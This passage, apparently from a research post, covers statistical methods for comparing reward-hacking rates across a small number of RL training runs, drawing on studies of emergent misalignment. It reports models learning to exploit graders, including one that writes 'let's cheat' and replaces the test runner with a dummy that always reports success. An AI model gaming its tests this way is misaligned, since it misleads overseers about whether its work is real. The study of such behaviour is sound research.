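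Complete separation can also be convincing when the permutation test is not significant. In *Steering RL Training*, three runs with the flaw ended with an average exploitation rate of 79%, and three runs without it stayed near zero. The permutation test gives p = 0.10, the lowest value possible with three runs per group, but few readers would doubt the effect. Models trained without the flaw are never rewarded for exploiting it, which is a strong reason to expect every such run to stay near zero. The permutation test doesn't account for this because it uses only the six rates.

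### Welch's t-test on the run averages

A t-test can reach lower p-values with three runs because it assumes more. It treats the run rates as draws from a normal distribution, estimates the spread from the data, and asks how many standard errors separate the two averages. Welch's version, which Colas and colleagues recommend, allows the two regimes to have different spreads:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂)/√(s₁²/k₁ + s₂²/k₂),

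where x̄ is the average observed rate of a regime's runs, s their standard deviation and k their number. Because s is itself uncertain, the gap has to be larger than the usual 1.96 standard errors. With five runs per regime and equal spreads, the threshold is 2.31. If the runs of one regime don't vary at all, it rises to 2.78, because all the information about the spread then comes from the other five runs. With three runs per regime and no variation in one of them, the threshold is 4.30.

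If the three exploiting runs in *Steering RL Training* had ended at 75%, 79% and 83%, and the other three at exactly zero, the gap would be 34 standard errors. Welch's t-test would give a p-value of about 0.0009, compared with 0.10 for the permutation test. The whole difference comes from the t-test's assumption that the rates are normally distributed, which three runs can't confirm. Under that assumption, three rates this close together make a future run near zero almost impossible. If runs can also fail to discover the exploit, the three rates are much weaker evidence that a fourth run would end near 79%.

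Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five runs of the same algorithm with the same settings, and Welch's test gave p = 0.031, a false positive. One test in 20 should produce such a result by chance. But when they repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two random groups, the false-positive rate was somewhat above 5% for small groups. They suspect this happened because the scores seemed to form two clusters. Exploitation rates also form two clusters when only some runs discover an exploit.

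In the hypothetical comparison with five runs per regime, Welch's test gives a significant result in almost exactly the same cases as Fisher's test, so its power is also about 2%.

Welch's test fails badly when the exploitation rate varies between runs in one regime but not in the other. Suppose every model from the first regime exploits in 1% of episodes, while in the second, one run in ten exploits in 10% of episodes and the rest never do. Both regimes have a mean of 1%. A team trains five models under each regime and tests each model on 1,000 episodes. In 59% of such experiments, the second regime produces no exploiting run. Its five measured rates are then all zero, while the first regime's cluster around 1%, and Welch's test almost always finds a significant difference. The test's false positive rate is therefore more than 50%, instead of the intended 5%.

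The permutation test would also give a low p-value here, 0.008. But it only tests whether the two regimes produce the same distribution of rates, which they don't, so it would be a mistake to read the result as a difference between the means. Complete separation of a few runs shows that the distributions differ, but the experimenter still has to ask whether either regime could have a rare, much worse outcome that her runs missed.

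### Resampling runs and tasks together

None of these tests accounts for the choice of test tasks. The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues developed for their 25 copies of BERT, handles the variation between runs and between tasks at once:

1. Draw as many runs as there were in the experiment, with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all. When the two regimes have separate runs, do this separately for each regime.
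2. Draw a new set of tasks in the same way, and use it for both regimes.
3. Recalculate the gap from the chosen runs and tasks.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The share of repetitions in which the gap has the opposite sign is a one-sided p-value.

Sellam and colleagues used the method to compare two ways of making BERT less prone to gender stereotypes. They either gave finished models extra training on text with swapped pronouns or trained new models on such text from the start. They tested 25 models of each kind on 60 occupations. Training from the start reduced the measure of bias from 0.256 to 0.192. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the models, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. An experimenter who considered only the variation between runs would have reported a highly significant result that could easily have disappeared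 with a different set of occupations.

The mathematical guarantee for the Multi-Bootstrap holds as the numbers of runs and tasks both become large. Twenty-five runs may be enough, but three to five are not. On average, resampling five runs understates the variance of their mean by a fifth, and resampling three understates it by a third. Unlike the t-test, which uses higher thresholds when there are few runs, the method also doesn't allow for uncertainty in the estimated spread. If the rates are normally distributed, the false-positive rate is about 12% with five runs per regime and 18% with three, by a rough calculation. Colas and colleagues measured about 10% for an ordinary bootstrap with five runs, and advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20.

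If none of the five students shows any exploits, the bootstrap interval for their mean exploitation rate has zero width at 0%, as the normal interval does for a test without exploits.

An experimenter with only a few runs and tasks can instead apply a permutation test to the run averages and limit her conclusion to the tasks she used. The Multi-Bootstrap is better once she has about 20 runs per regime.

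### Models of how runs vary

In a hierarchical model, each run draws its exploitation rate from its regime's distribution, and the run's episodes produce exploits at that rate. The variance formula that Milletarì and Kundu derived for tasks needs only the mean and variance of the distribution of rates, while a full model must also specify that distribution's shape.

The most common choice is the beta-binomial model. Run i has an exploit rate pᵢ drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution, and the number of exploits in its n episodes is binomial with that rate. The regime's mean is μ = a/(a + b), and the intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The experimenter estimates a and b for each regime and compares the means. The model separates sampling noise from real differences between runs and can combine runs with different numbers of episodes.

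In the Bayesian version, the experimenter also chooses prior distributions for the mean and for τ², and the result is a probability distribution over possible gaps. Unlike the t-test or the bootstrap, this method still works when all the runs are clean. But three to five runs contain very little information about τ², so most of it has to come from the prior.

An invented example shows how much the prior matters. Three directly trained models have exploitation rates of 4%, 5% and 6%, and three students have rates of 1%, 2% and 3%. We assume enough test episodes to ignore sampling noise, normally distributed rates, and the same τ in both regimes. The table compares a vague prior with two that carry as much weight as the six runs.

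| Prior for τ | Estimate of τ | Probability that direct training has the higher mean |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1.0 point | 98.9% |
| Centered near 1 point | 1.0 point | 99.7% |
| Centered near 5 points | 3.6 points | 83% |

Every row of the table uses the same data with a different prior. An experimenter who expects runs of a recipe to be similar will consider the question settled, while one who has seen a few runs jump to high exploitation rates will want more evidence. The best source for the prior is earlier runs of similar recipes on similar tasks. If there are none, the team should report the answer under several priors, as in the table, and say which it finds most plausible.

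The shape of the distribution also matters, and a beta distribution fits all-or-nothing exploitation poorly. The hypothetical direct-training regime has a mean of 3% and an intraclass correlation of 0.072, and 70% of its runs never exploit. Under a beta distribution with the same mean and correlation, only 18% of runs would have no exploits in 1,000 episodes. The probability of three such clean runs would be 0.6%, compared with 34% in the actual regime. The beta-binomial model would therefore greatly overstate the evidence that three clean runs provide against a mean of 3%.

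A mixture model fits better, with one parameter for the share of runs that discover the exploit and others for how often those runs use it. With five runs per regime, however, there may be only one or two exploiting runs, or none, which leaves almost no data for estimating how often exploiting runs use the exploit. For three to five runs, an exact test on the number of exploiting runs, reported with every run's rate, usually represents the evidence more faithfully than a model whose results depend mostly on its assumptions.

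### When no run exploits, or no difference appears

If every run is clean, the team can still put an upper limit on the share of exploiting runs. The reasoning behind the rule of three applies to runs as well, but the shortcut 3/k is too rough for so few of them. After k clean runs, the exact one-sided 95% limit is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Clean runs, with no exploiting run | Share of exploiting runs could be as high as |
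|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |

In the hypothetical comparison, where one student in ten exploits, all ten students would be clean 35% of the time. Ten clean students therefore don't show that distillation is safe, however many episodes the team runs on each.

A nonsignificant difference also needs careful reporting, and a confidence interval is far more informative than the word "insignificant". With 20 runs per regime, the most likely outcome is 6 exploiting runs under direct training and 2 under distillation, for which Fisher's test gives p = 0.24. This result does not show that exploitation is equally common under both regimes. The observed difference in shares is 20 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −4 to 44. Since exploiting runs exploit in 10% of episodes, the mean rate under direct training could be anywhere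 from slightly lower than under distillation to about 4 points higher.

These limits bear on a recent negative result about misalignment. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov tested whether models that learn to exploit also become misaligned in other ways, as Anthropic had found. They trained two large open models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on varied coding environments with exploitable graders. Unlike Anthropic in its main experiments and AISI in its replication, they didn't first train the models on documents describing the exploits.

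Both models learned to exploit, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. It also learned to replace the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. But scores on Anthropic's six tests of misaligned behavior were about zero, except on one test where Kimi sometimes misbehaved, as it had before the training. The automated auditor found no significant difference between the trained and untrained versions of GPT-OSS.

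Yudelson and Ivanov don't state how many runs they trained per model, though they refer to "the gpt-oss-120b run" in the singular. They acknowledge that they may have tried too few seeds. If they trained one run per model, up to 95% of runs of the same recipe could still end in broad misalignment. With three runs, the limit would be 63%. Their many tests don't lower these limits, because they all measure the same trained models. They also tried to provoke misalignment by taking a model that already exploited and training it further under a prompt that strictly forbade exploiting. This doesn't lower the limits either, because that model came from the same original run.

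Still, one clean run is enough to refute the claim that learning to exploit always makes these models broadly misaligned, assuming the tests would have detected the misalignment. They probably would have, since the same kinds of test found it in other studies. The run is much weaker evidence that such misalignment is rare.

With few runs, the disagreement with earlier studies could be due to the random seed alone. Yudelson and Ivanov describe AISI's results as varying widely between seeds, and if 50% of runs were misaligned, two studies with one run each would disagree half the time by chance. Yudelson and Ivanov also consider several other causes, any of which could be right, including the choice of models, the greater variety of exploits, the missing documents and details of the training algorithm.

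A reader who commented on the post claims that several private attempts to produce broad misalignment in this way failed and were never published. If so, the earlier positive results could look more typical than they are. It would help if researchers also published their clean runs, with the number of seeds, so that other teams could add them to their own. If three teams each had five clean runs of the same recipe, pooling them would lower the upper limit on the exploitation rate from 45% to 18%.

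## Dividing a budget between training runs and test episodes

The hypothetical team needs about 60 runs per regime to tell a mean exploitation rate of 3% from one of 1%. Training and testing draw on the same budget, so the team has to decide how many test episodes to give each run. The best number depends on how much it costs to train a run relative to running an episode.

### The best number of episodes per run

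Suppose a run costs R to train and a test episode costs e. With k runs and n episodes per run, the team spends k × (R + ne) on a regime, and its estimate of the mean rate has a variance of (τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/n)/k. Multiplying the two removes k:

cost × variance = τ²R + E[p(1 − p)]e + τ²ne + E[p(1 − p)]R/n.

The smaller this product, the more precision the team gets for its money. Only the last two terms depend on n. One grows with n and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Solving for n, and writing the result with the intraclass correlation ρ (the share of variance that lies between runs), gives

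n = √[(R/e) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

The total budget doesn't appear in this formula, so a team with more money should train more runs and test each one on the same number of episodes as before.

For direct training in the hypothetical comparison, ρ is 0.072, so (1 − ρ)/ρ is about 12.9. If a test episode costs $1, the best number of episodes per run is √(60 × 12.9), or about 28, for a $60 run and about 800 for a $50,000 run. The table shows what the whole comparison would cost at 80% power.

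| Episodes per run | Runs per regime | Total with $60 runs | Total with $50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 130 | $18,200 | $13.0 million |
| 28 | 84 | $14,800 | $8.4 million |
| 100 | 66 | $21,100 | $6.6 million |
| 800 | 60 | $103,000 | $6.1 million |
| 10,000 | 59 | $1.2 million | $7.1 million |

Training alone, for 60 runs per regime, costs $7,200 at the lower price and $6 million at the higher one. With cheap runs, the best plan is to train more than 60 and test each one lightly. (These totals assume that both kinds of run cost the same. A distilled run includes training its teacher, so it will usually cost more.)

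The team has to choose the number of episodes without knowing ρ, but using half or twice the best number raises the cost by only about 11% with $60 runs and by less than 1% with $50,000 runs.

Twenty-eight episodes per run are enough to estimate a regime's mean but not to classify individual runs. A model that exploits in 10% of episodes would show no exploits in 5% of 28-episode tests. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of honest episodes, a clean model would be flagged at least once in 25% of tests. A team that wants to count exploiting runs should therefore test each run on more episodes or retest the flagged runs.

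### What training runs cost

A small training run costs about $40 to $60. In *Steering RL Training*, a run took about three hours on four H200 graphics processors (GPUs), or 12 GPU-hours. Runs that also stored the model's internal activations took about 3.5 hours on five GPUs and cost about $60 each, or $3.43 per GPU-hour. At that rate, a run that didn't store activations would cost about $41.

Deng and colleagues trained a model of the same size on older A100 GPUs, at about 49 GPU-hours per run. Their full collection of 325 runs, many of them with a smaller model, took about 9,000 GPU-hours and covered 33 settings, with about ten runs per setting.

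Replication is much harder at larger scales. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways to train models on mathematics problems. Comparison runs with an 8-billion-parameter model took up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the longest run took 100,000. They give the same figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Verma describes the published frontier as a 32-billion-parameter model trained on dozens of GPUs for two weeks. With 48 GPUs, that would be about 16,000 GPU-hours.

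The next table applies the $3.43 rate to all of these runs. The resulting costs are only a rough guide because the runs used different chips, and the GB200s that Khatri and colleagues used generally cost more to rent than H200s.

| Run | GPU-hours | One run | 120 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training*, 4 billion parameters | 12 | $41 | $4,900 |
| Deng and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 49 | $170 | $20,000 |
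| Khatri and colleagues, comparison run | 16,000 | $55,000 | $6.6 million |
| Khatri and colleagues, longest run | 100,000 | $340,000 | $41 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 | $340,000 | $41 million |

A comparison with 120 runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each would use almost five times as much computing time as Khatri and colleagues' entire study. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so repeating it 120 times would use four and a half times as much as the pretraining. Companies have since increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

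The price of an episode varies just as widely. A run in *Steering RL Training* contained 51,200 training attempts, so each attempt cost less than a tenth of a cent, including its share of the model updates. A test answer of the same length should cost no more than that. With R/e at 51,200, the formula gives an optimum of about 810 test answers per run. The experimenters used 1,130 per model, which was close to the optimum and cost about $1.

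A price of $1 per episode is more realistic for agents that take many steps, or when humans check the results. Thaman's estimate of $5 to $50 per episode for leading commercial models would reduce the best number of test episodes for a $50,000 training run from 800 to between 110 and 360.

### One seed for each of 104 fine-tunes

Many studies use their whole training budget to cover more conditions, with no repeat runs. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) present EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, with one run for each of the 104 combinations. They say that trying several seeds and configurations for every combination would have required substantially more computing time.

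The study scores each model by how much more often it misbehaves after fine-tuning, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Its 95% intervals come from resampling the test questions. Domingues and colleagues state that these intervals leave out the variation between training seeds and between adapter configurations, so they understate the total uncertainty.

Variation between seeds affects the middle of the study's ranking more than the ends. Qwen3-8B scored 0.236 and Gemma-3-12B scored 0.220, and the study treats them as different because their intervals don't overlap. Each score averages 13 fine-tunes. If the standard deviation between seeds for a single fine-tune were slightly more than 0.02, the gap would no longer be significant. Ministral-3-14B leads the next model by 0.259, and that lead would remain significant unless the standard deviation reached about 0.34.

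A partial replication would have taken far fewer runs than repeating everything. Two more seeds for each of ten combinations would have added 20 fine-tunes to the 104. Pooling the spread within those ten would estimate the standard deviation between seeds, with a 95% interval from about 23% below the estimate to 44% above it. Pooling works if the spread is similar across combinations, so it would work less well for exploitation, where one recipe's runs may all behave alike while another's split into two groups.

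### How much each extra seed helps

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how uncertainty falls as seeds are added. CRAX is a set of simulated robot tasks for testing methods that try to earn rewards while obeying safety limits. The simulation is fast enough that a run on one of the tasks takes about 13 minutes on one GPU. They trained eight methods on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval fell from about 90% of the average score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, then shrank slowly as more seeds were added.

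The first few runs help so much partly because they let us estimate how much results vary between runs. A 95% t-interval multiplies the standard error by 12.7 with two runs, 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five.

But these results don't show that five seeds are enough for studying rare exploitation. With a t-interval, a half-width of 22% at five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18% of the mean. In the hypothetical direct-training regime, the standard deviation is about 150% of the mean, so five runs would typically give a half-width of 190%, and even 20 runs would give about 71%.

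Some of the robot tasks were more like exploitation. On the hardest ones, the interval's half-width stayed around 30% because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar results, so an experimenter who stopped there would have had no warning that later runs would differ.

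### Cheaper replicates

If full-size runs are too expensive, a team can look for cheaper substitutes. Some of these change the training regime under study, and others repeat only part of it.

Deng and colleagues' runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 13 GPU-hours, roughly a quarter of what runs with a 4-billion-parameter model took. These smaller runs include every random step of the recipe, but they only show how much small models vary. A large model may find an exploit that a small one never tries, or honestly solve tasks that a small one can pass only by cheating. Small runs are therefore better for discovering that a recipe is unstable than for estimating a large model's exploitation rate.

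**Low-rank adapters** are small matrices added to some of a model's layers and trained in place of the model's own weights. They save memory, and *Steering RL Training*, Deng and colleagues, and Jose and Stastny all used them. But the parts of the model that the adapters don't reach stay fixed, so these runs miss any variation that training those parts would produce. Domingues and colleagues suspect that this explains their strangest result, in which fine-tuning barely changed Qwen3.8-27B's rate of misbehavior (from 13.5% to 13.7%). In 48 of that model's 64 layers, the adapters didn't modify the component that combines information from different tokens. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the whole model, but a team that used adapters on such a model could mistake a limit of the adapters for a sign that the training setup is safe.

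**Shorter runs.** Jose and Stastny's reinforcement learning lasted only 24 steps, which was enough because the prompt told the model about the exploits. Without such hints, a shorter run has less time to discover an exploit. Suppose that in the hypothetical comparison, where 30% and 10% of runs exploit, a run is equally likely to discover an exploit at any point in training. Halving the length would reduce these shares to 16% and 5%. The team would then need about 116 runs per regime instead of 59, so it would spend as much as before, and its answer would apply to a different regime with shorter training. In practice it would spend more, because some exploits would be discovered too late to spread before training ended.

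Shorter runs can also give the wrong ranking. Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look better with little computing time can be worse with more. To address this, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of each run and extended it. For their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. This works for the share of problems a model solves, which rises smoothly. It doesn't work for exploitation if the model hasn't yet found an exploit, because there is no rise to fit.

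**Branching from a shared checkpoint.** A team can train one model partway, save a checkpoint, and finish the training several times with different seeds. The branches share everything that happened before the checkpoint, so their differences reveal nothing about variation in that part. Let A be the variance that comes from the shared part and B the variance that comes from the branches. By the same reasoning as for episodes, the best number of branches per checkpoint is

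√[(cost of the shared part / cost of a branch) × B/A].

Branching halfway through reinforcement learning is inefficient in the hypothetical regime. If the exploit emerges in the first half of training, every branch inherits it, so A is 46% of the total variance. The two halves use the same amount of compute, and the formula gives 1.1 branches, which means training every run separately. Ten branches from one checkpoint would use as much compute as 5.5 full runs but provide only about as much information as two.

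Branching makes more sense when the shared part takes a lot of compute and adds little variation. Jose and Stastny, for example, seem to have branched four runs from a single document-trained model. Splitting the runs between two such models would have taken more compute but given some indication of whether the document training itself adds variation.

The same formula can set the number of students to train per teacher. Verma relays a report from the Qwen team that on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them token by token, reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the compute of reinforcement learning. If training a student takes a tenth of the compute of training its teacher, and teachers and students each account for half the variance, the formula gives about three students per teacher.

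### Pairing runs

Pairing reduces the number of runs when something makes two runs from different regimes turn out alike. With k pairs, the same between-run variance τ² in both regimes, and a correlation r between the members of a pair, the variance of the estimated gap is

2τ²(1 − r)/k.

At r = 0, pairing gives the same precision as unpaired runs. At r = 0.5, it gives that precision with half as many runs. If r is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise.

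In the hypothetical comparison, each teacher is naturally paired with its own student. If students exploit only when their teachers do, the correlation is about 0.5, and the team needs about 31 pairs, which take 31 reinforcement learning runs and 31 distillations. If the students came from teachers unrelated to the direct runs, the team would need 118 reinforcement learning runs (59 direct runs and 59 teachers) and 59 distillations. Pairing therefore removes almost three quarters of the reinforcement learning runs.

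For an exact test, the team can count the pairs in which only one model exploits. If the regimes are equally likely to produce exploiting models, the exploiting model in such a pair is as likely to be the teacher as the student. If the exploiting models in six such pairs are all teachers or all students, p = 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. Here, 20% of pairs would have an exploiting teacher and a clean student, so the team would need about 38 pairs for an 80% chance of seeing at least six. Fisher's test needs about 72 unpaired runs per regime.

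Giving two runs the same seed number is a much weaker form of pairing. The seed determines the sequence of random numbers, but their effect depends on the model. Suppose the next random number is 0.305, and the program picks a certain token if the number is below that token's probability. A model that gives the token a probability of 31% will write it, while a model that gives it 30% will write something else. The two answers then diverge, training reinforces different text, and later random numbers are used at unrelated points in the text. In the training setup that Khatri and colleagues prefer, the model that writes the answers also receives new weights while it is writing. The result depends on when the weights arrive, so repeating a recipe with the same seed may not reproduce the run.

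Domingues and colleagues trained most of their misaligned models alongside a control that used the same seed and the same prompts but harmless answers. They say that differences between the two therefore can't come from training randomness. The shared seed does rule out some causes, such as a different starting point for the adapter. But another shared seed might give a different gap, and a single pair can't show how much the gap varies. (Their controls stayed near zero on average, so this doesn't threaten the finding that the harmful answers cause misalignment.)

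A shared order of training problems might produce some correlation, because Deng and colleagues found that the order strongly affects when exploitation begins. The team can estimate r from its own pairs, but a few pairs give a poor estimate. If five pairs show a correlation of zero, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.9. A paired t-test on five pairs also requires a gap of 2.78 standard errors, versus 2.31 for two independent groups of five with equal spread. Pairing by seed number can therefore reduce power if it doesn't make the runs more alike.

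### Adding runs until the result is clear

A team that finds no significant difference after five runs per regime may want to train five more and test again. If it stops as soon as the result is significant, it will get too many false positives, because each test gives noise another chance to produce a significant result. With normally distributed rates and equal batches, testing at the 5% level after each batch gives a false-positive rate of about 8% with two tests, 11% with three, 14% with five and 19% with ten. The rate approaches 100% as the number of tests increases.

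The team can still check its results early if it plans the checks in advance and uses a stricter threshold for each. With three equally spaced tests, a threshold of 2.2% each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. If 90% of directly trained models and 10% of students exploit, a team that uses Fisher's test after 5, 10 and 15 runs per regime would stop after the first batch about 35% of the time and by the second more than 90% of the time. Stopping after the first batch requires all five directly trained models and no students to exploit.

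Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, developed a method of this kind for comparing reinforcement learning algorithms:

1. Choose a batch size, such as five runs per algorithm, and a maximum number of runs.
2. Train one batch and compare the algorithms with a permutation test. The method sets the threshold so that the chance of any false positive, over all tests and all pairs of algorithms, stays below the chosen level.
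3. If the difference is significant, stop. Otherwise, train another batch and test all the runs together.
4. Stop at the maximum even if no difference has appeared.

In Mathieu and colleagues' example with simulated robots, five runs per algorithm were enough to separate the algorithms SAC and PPO on one task. On another task, the test reached its maximum of 30 runs without separating them. This result doesn't show that the two algorithms perform equally, although Mathieu and colleagues describe it that way.

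They also found that researchers rarely train that many runs. Of 18 papers at a major 2022 conference that used this family of robot tasks, 11 had three to five runs and only three had more than ten.

Sequential testing saves the most when the difference is large. With shares of 30% and 10%, even a single test of 30 runs per regime would have at most about 50% power, so the hypothetical team would usually reach 30 runs per regime without an answer. It would have to plan for more than 60 runs per regime. The team must also wait for each batch to finish before starting the next. Three batches of three-hour runs fit into a day, but three batches of two-week runs take six weeks.

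AdaStop's exact guarantee for small samples covers only the hypothesis that the algorithms have the same distribution of scores, and Mathieu and colleagues leave an exact guarantee about means to future work. A significant result therefore doesn't show that the means differ, as with a permutation test on a fixed number of runs. The method could also stop after five runs per regime, before a rare bad run appears, which would make the regime that produces such runs look safer than it is.

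### Predicting exploitation without training

Simulated training runs need almost no compute. For each training problem, Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, tracks only the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, an exploit, or something else, and it doesn't represent the model's weights. At each step it samples attempts and then updates the probabilities. Reinforcing an exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on others, and the strength of these effects is estimated from real runs.

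A simulator fitted to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted when exploitation would begin under eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model. Its predicted median onsets had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual medians across the eight recipes, compared with 0.67 when five real runs of each recipe were used to predict another five. But the simulator had almost no advantage in predicting early onsets, which matter most to a team deciding how long it can safely train. For the step by which a fifth of runs have begun to exploit, its average loss was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for five real runs, and it did worse on three of the eight recipes.

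The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while five real runs of all eight recipes would take almost 2,000. But the simulator also needs the model's starting probabilities. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems before training, about a million in total, which is roughly the number that 20 training runs generate. They mention this step when comparing compute but give no figure for it. A team can reuse the answers for every recipe that begins from the same model, so the simulator is most useful for screening many recipes.

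Deng and colleagues present SimHack as a tool for predicting onset and comparing the risks of different recipes "rather than as an exact surrogate" for real training. They acknowledge that the simulated runs don't always match the real ones. They tested it only on coding exercises with a known loophole, and it works only when the recipes draw on the same pool of problems.

The simulator is least reliable for exploits so rare that the starting model never shows them. Their measured starting probability is then zero, and the simulator replaces it with a small positive number. That number can determine how soon the exploit appears in the simulated runs.

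A hundred simulated runs also don't count as a hundred runs of the regime, because they all depend on the same ten real runs and would share any error in the fitted model. The hypothetical team could use such a simulator to choose settings for direct training, but would still have to train real students to compare the two regimes, because the simulator has no rule for how a student learns from a teacher's answers.
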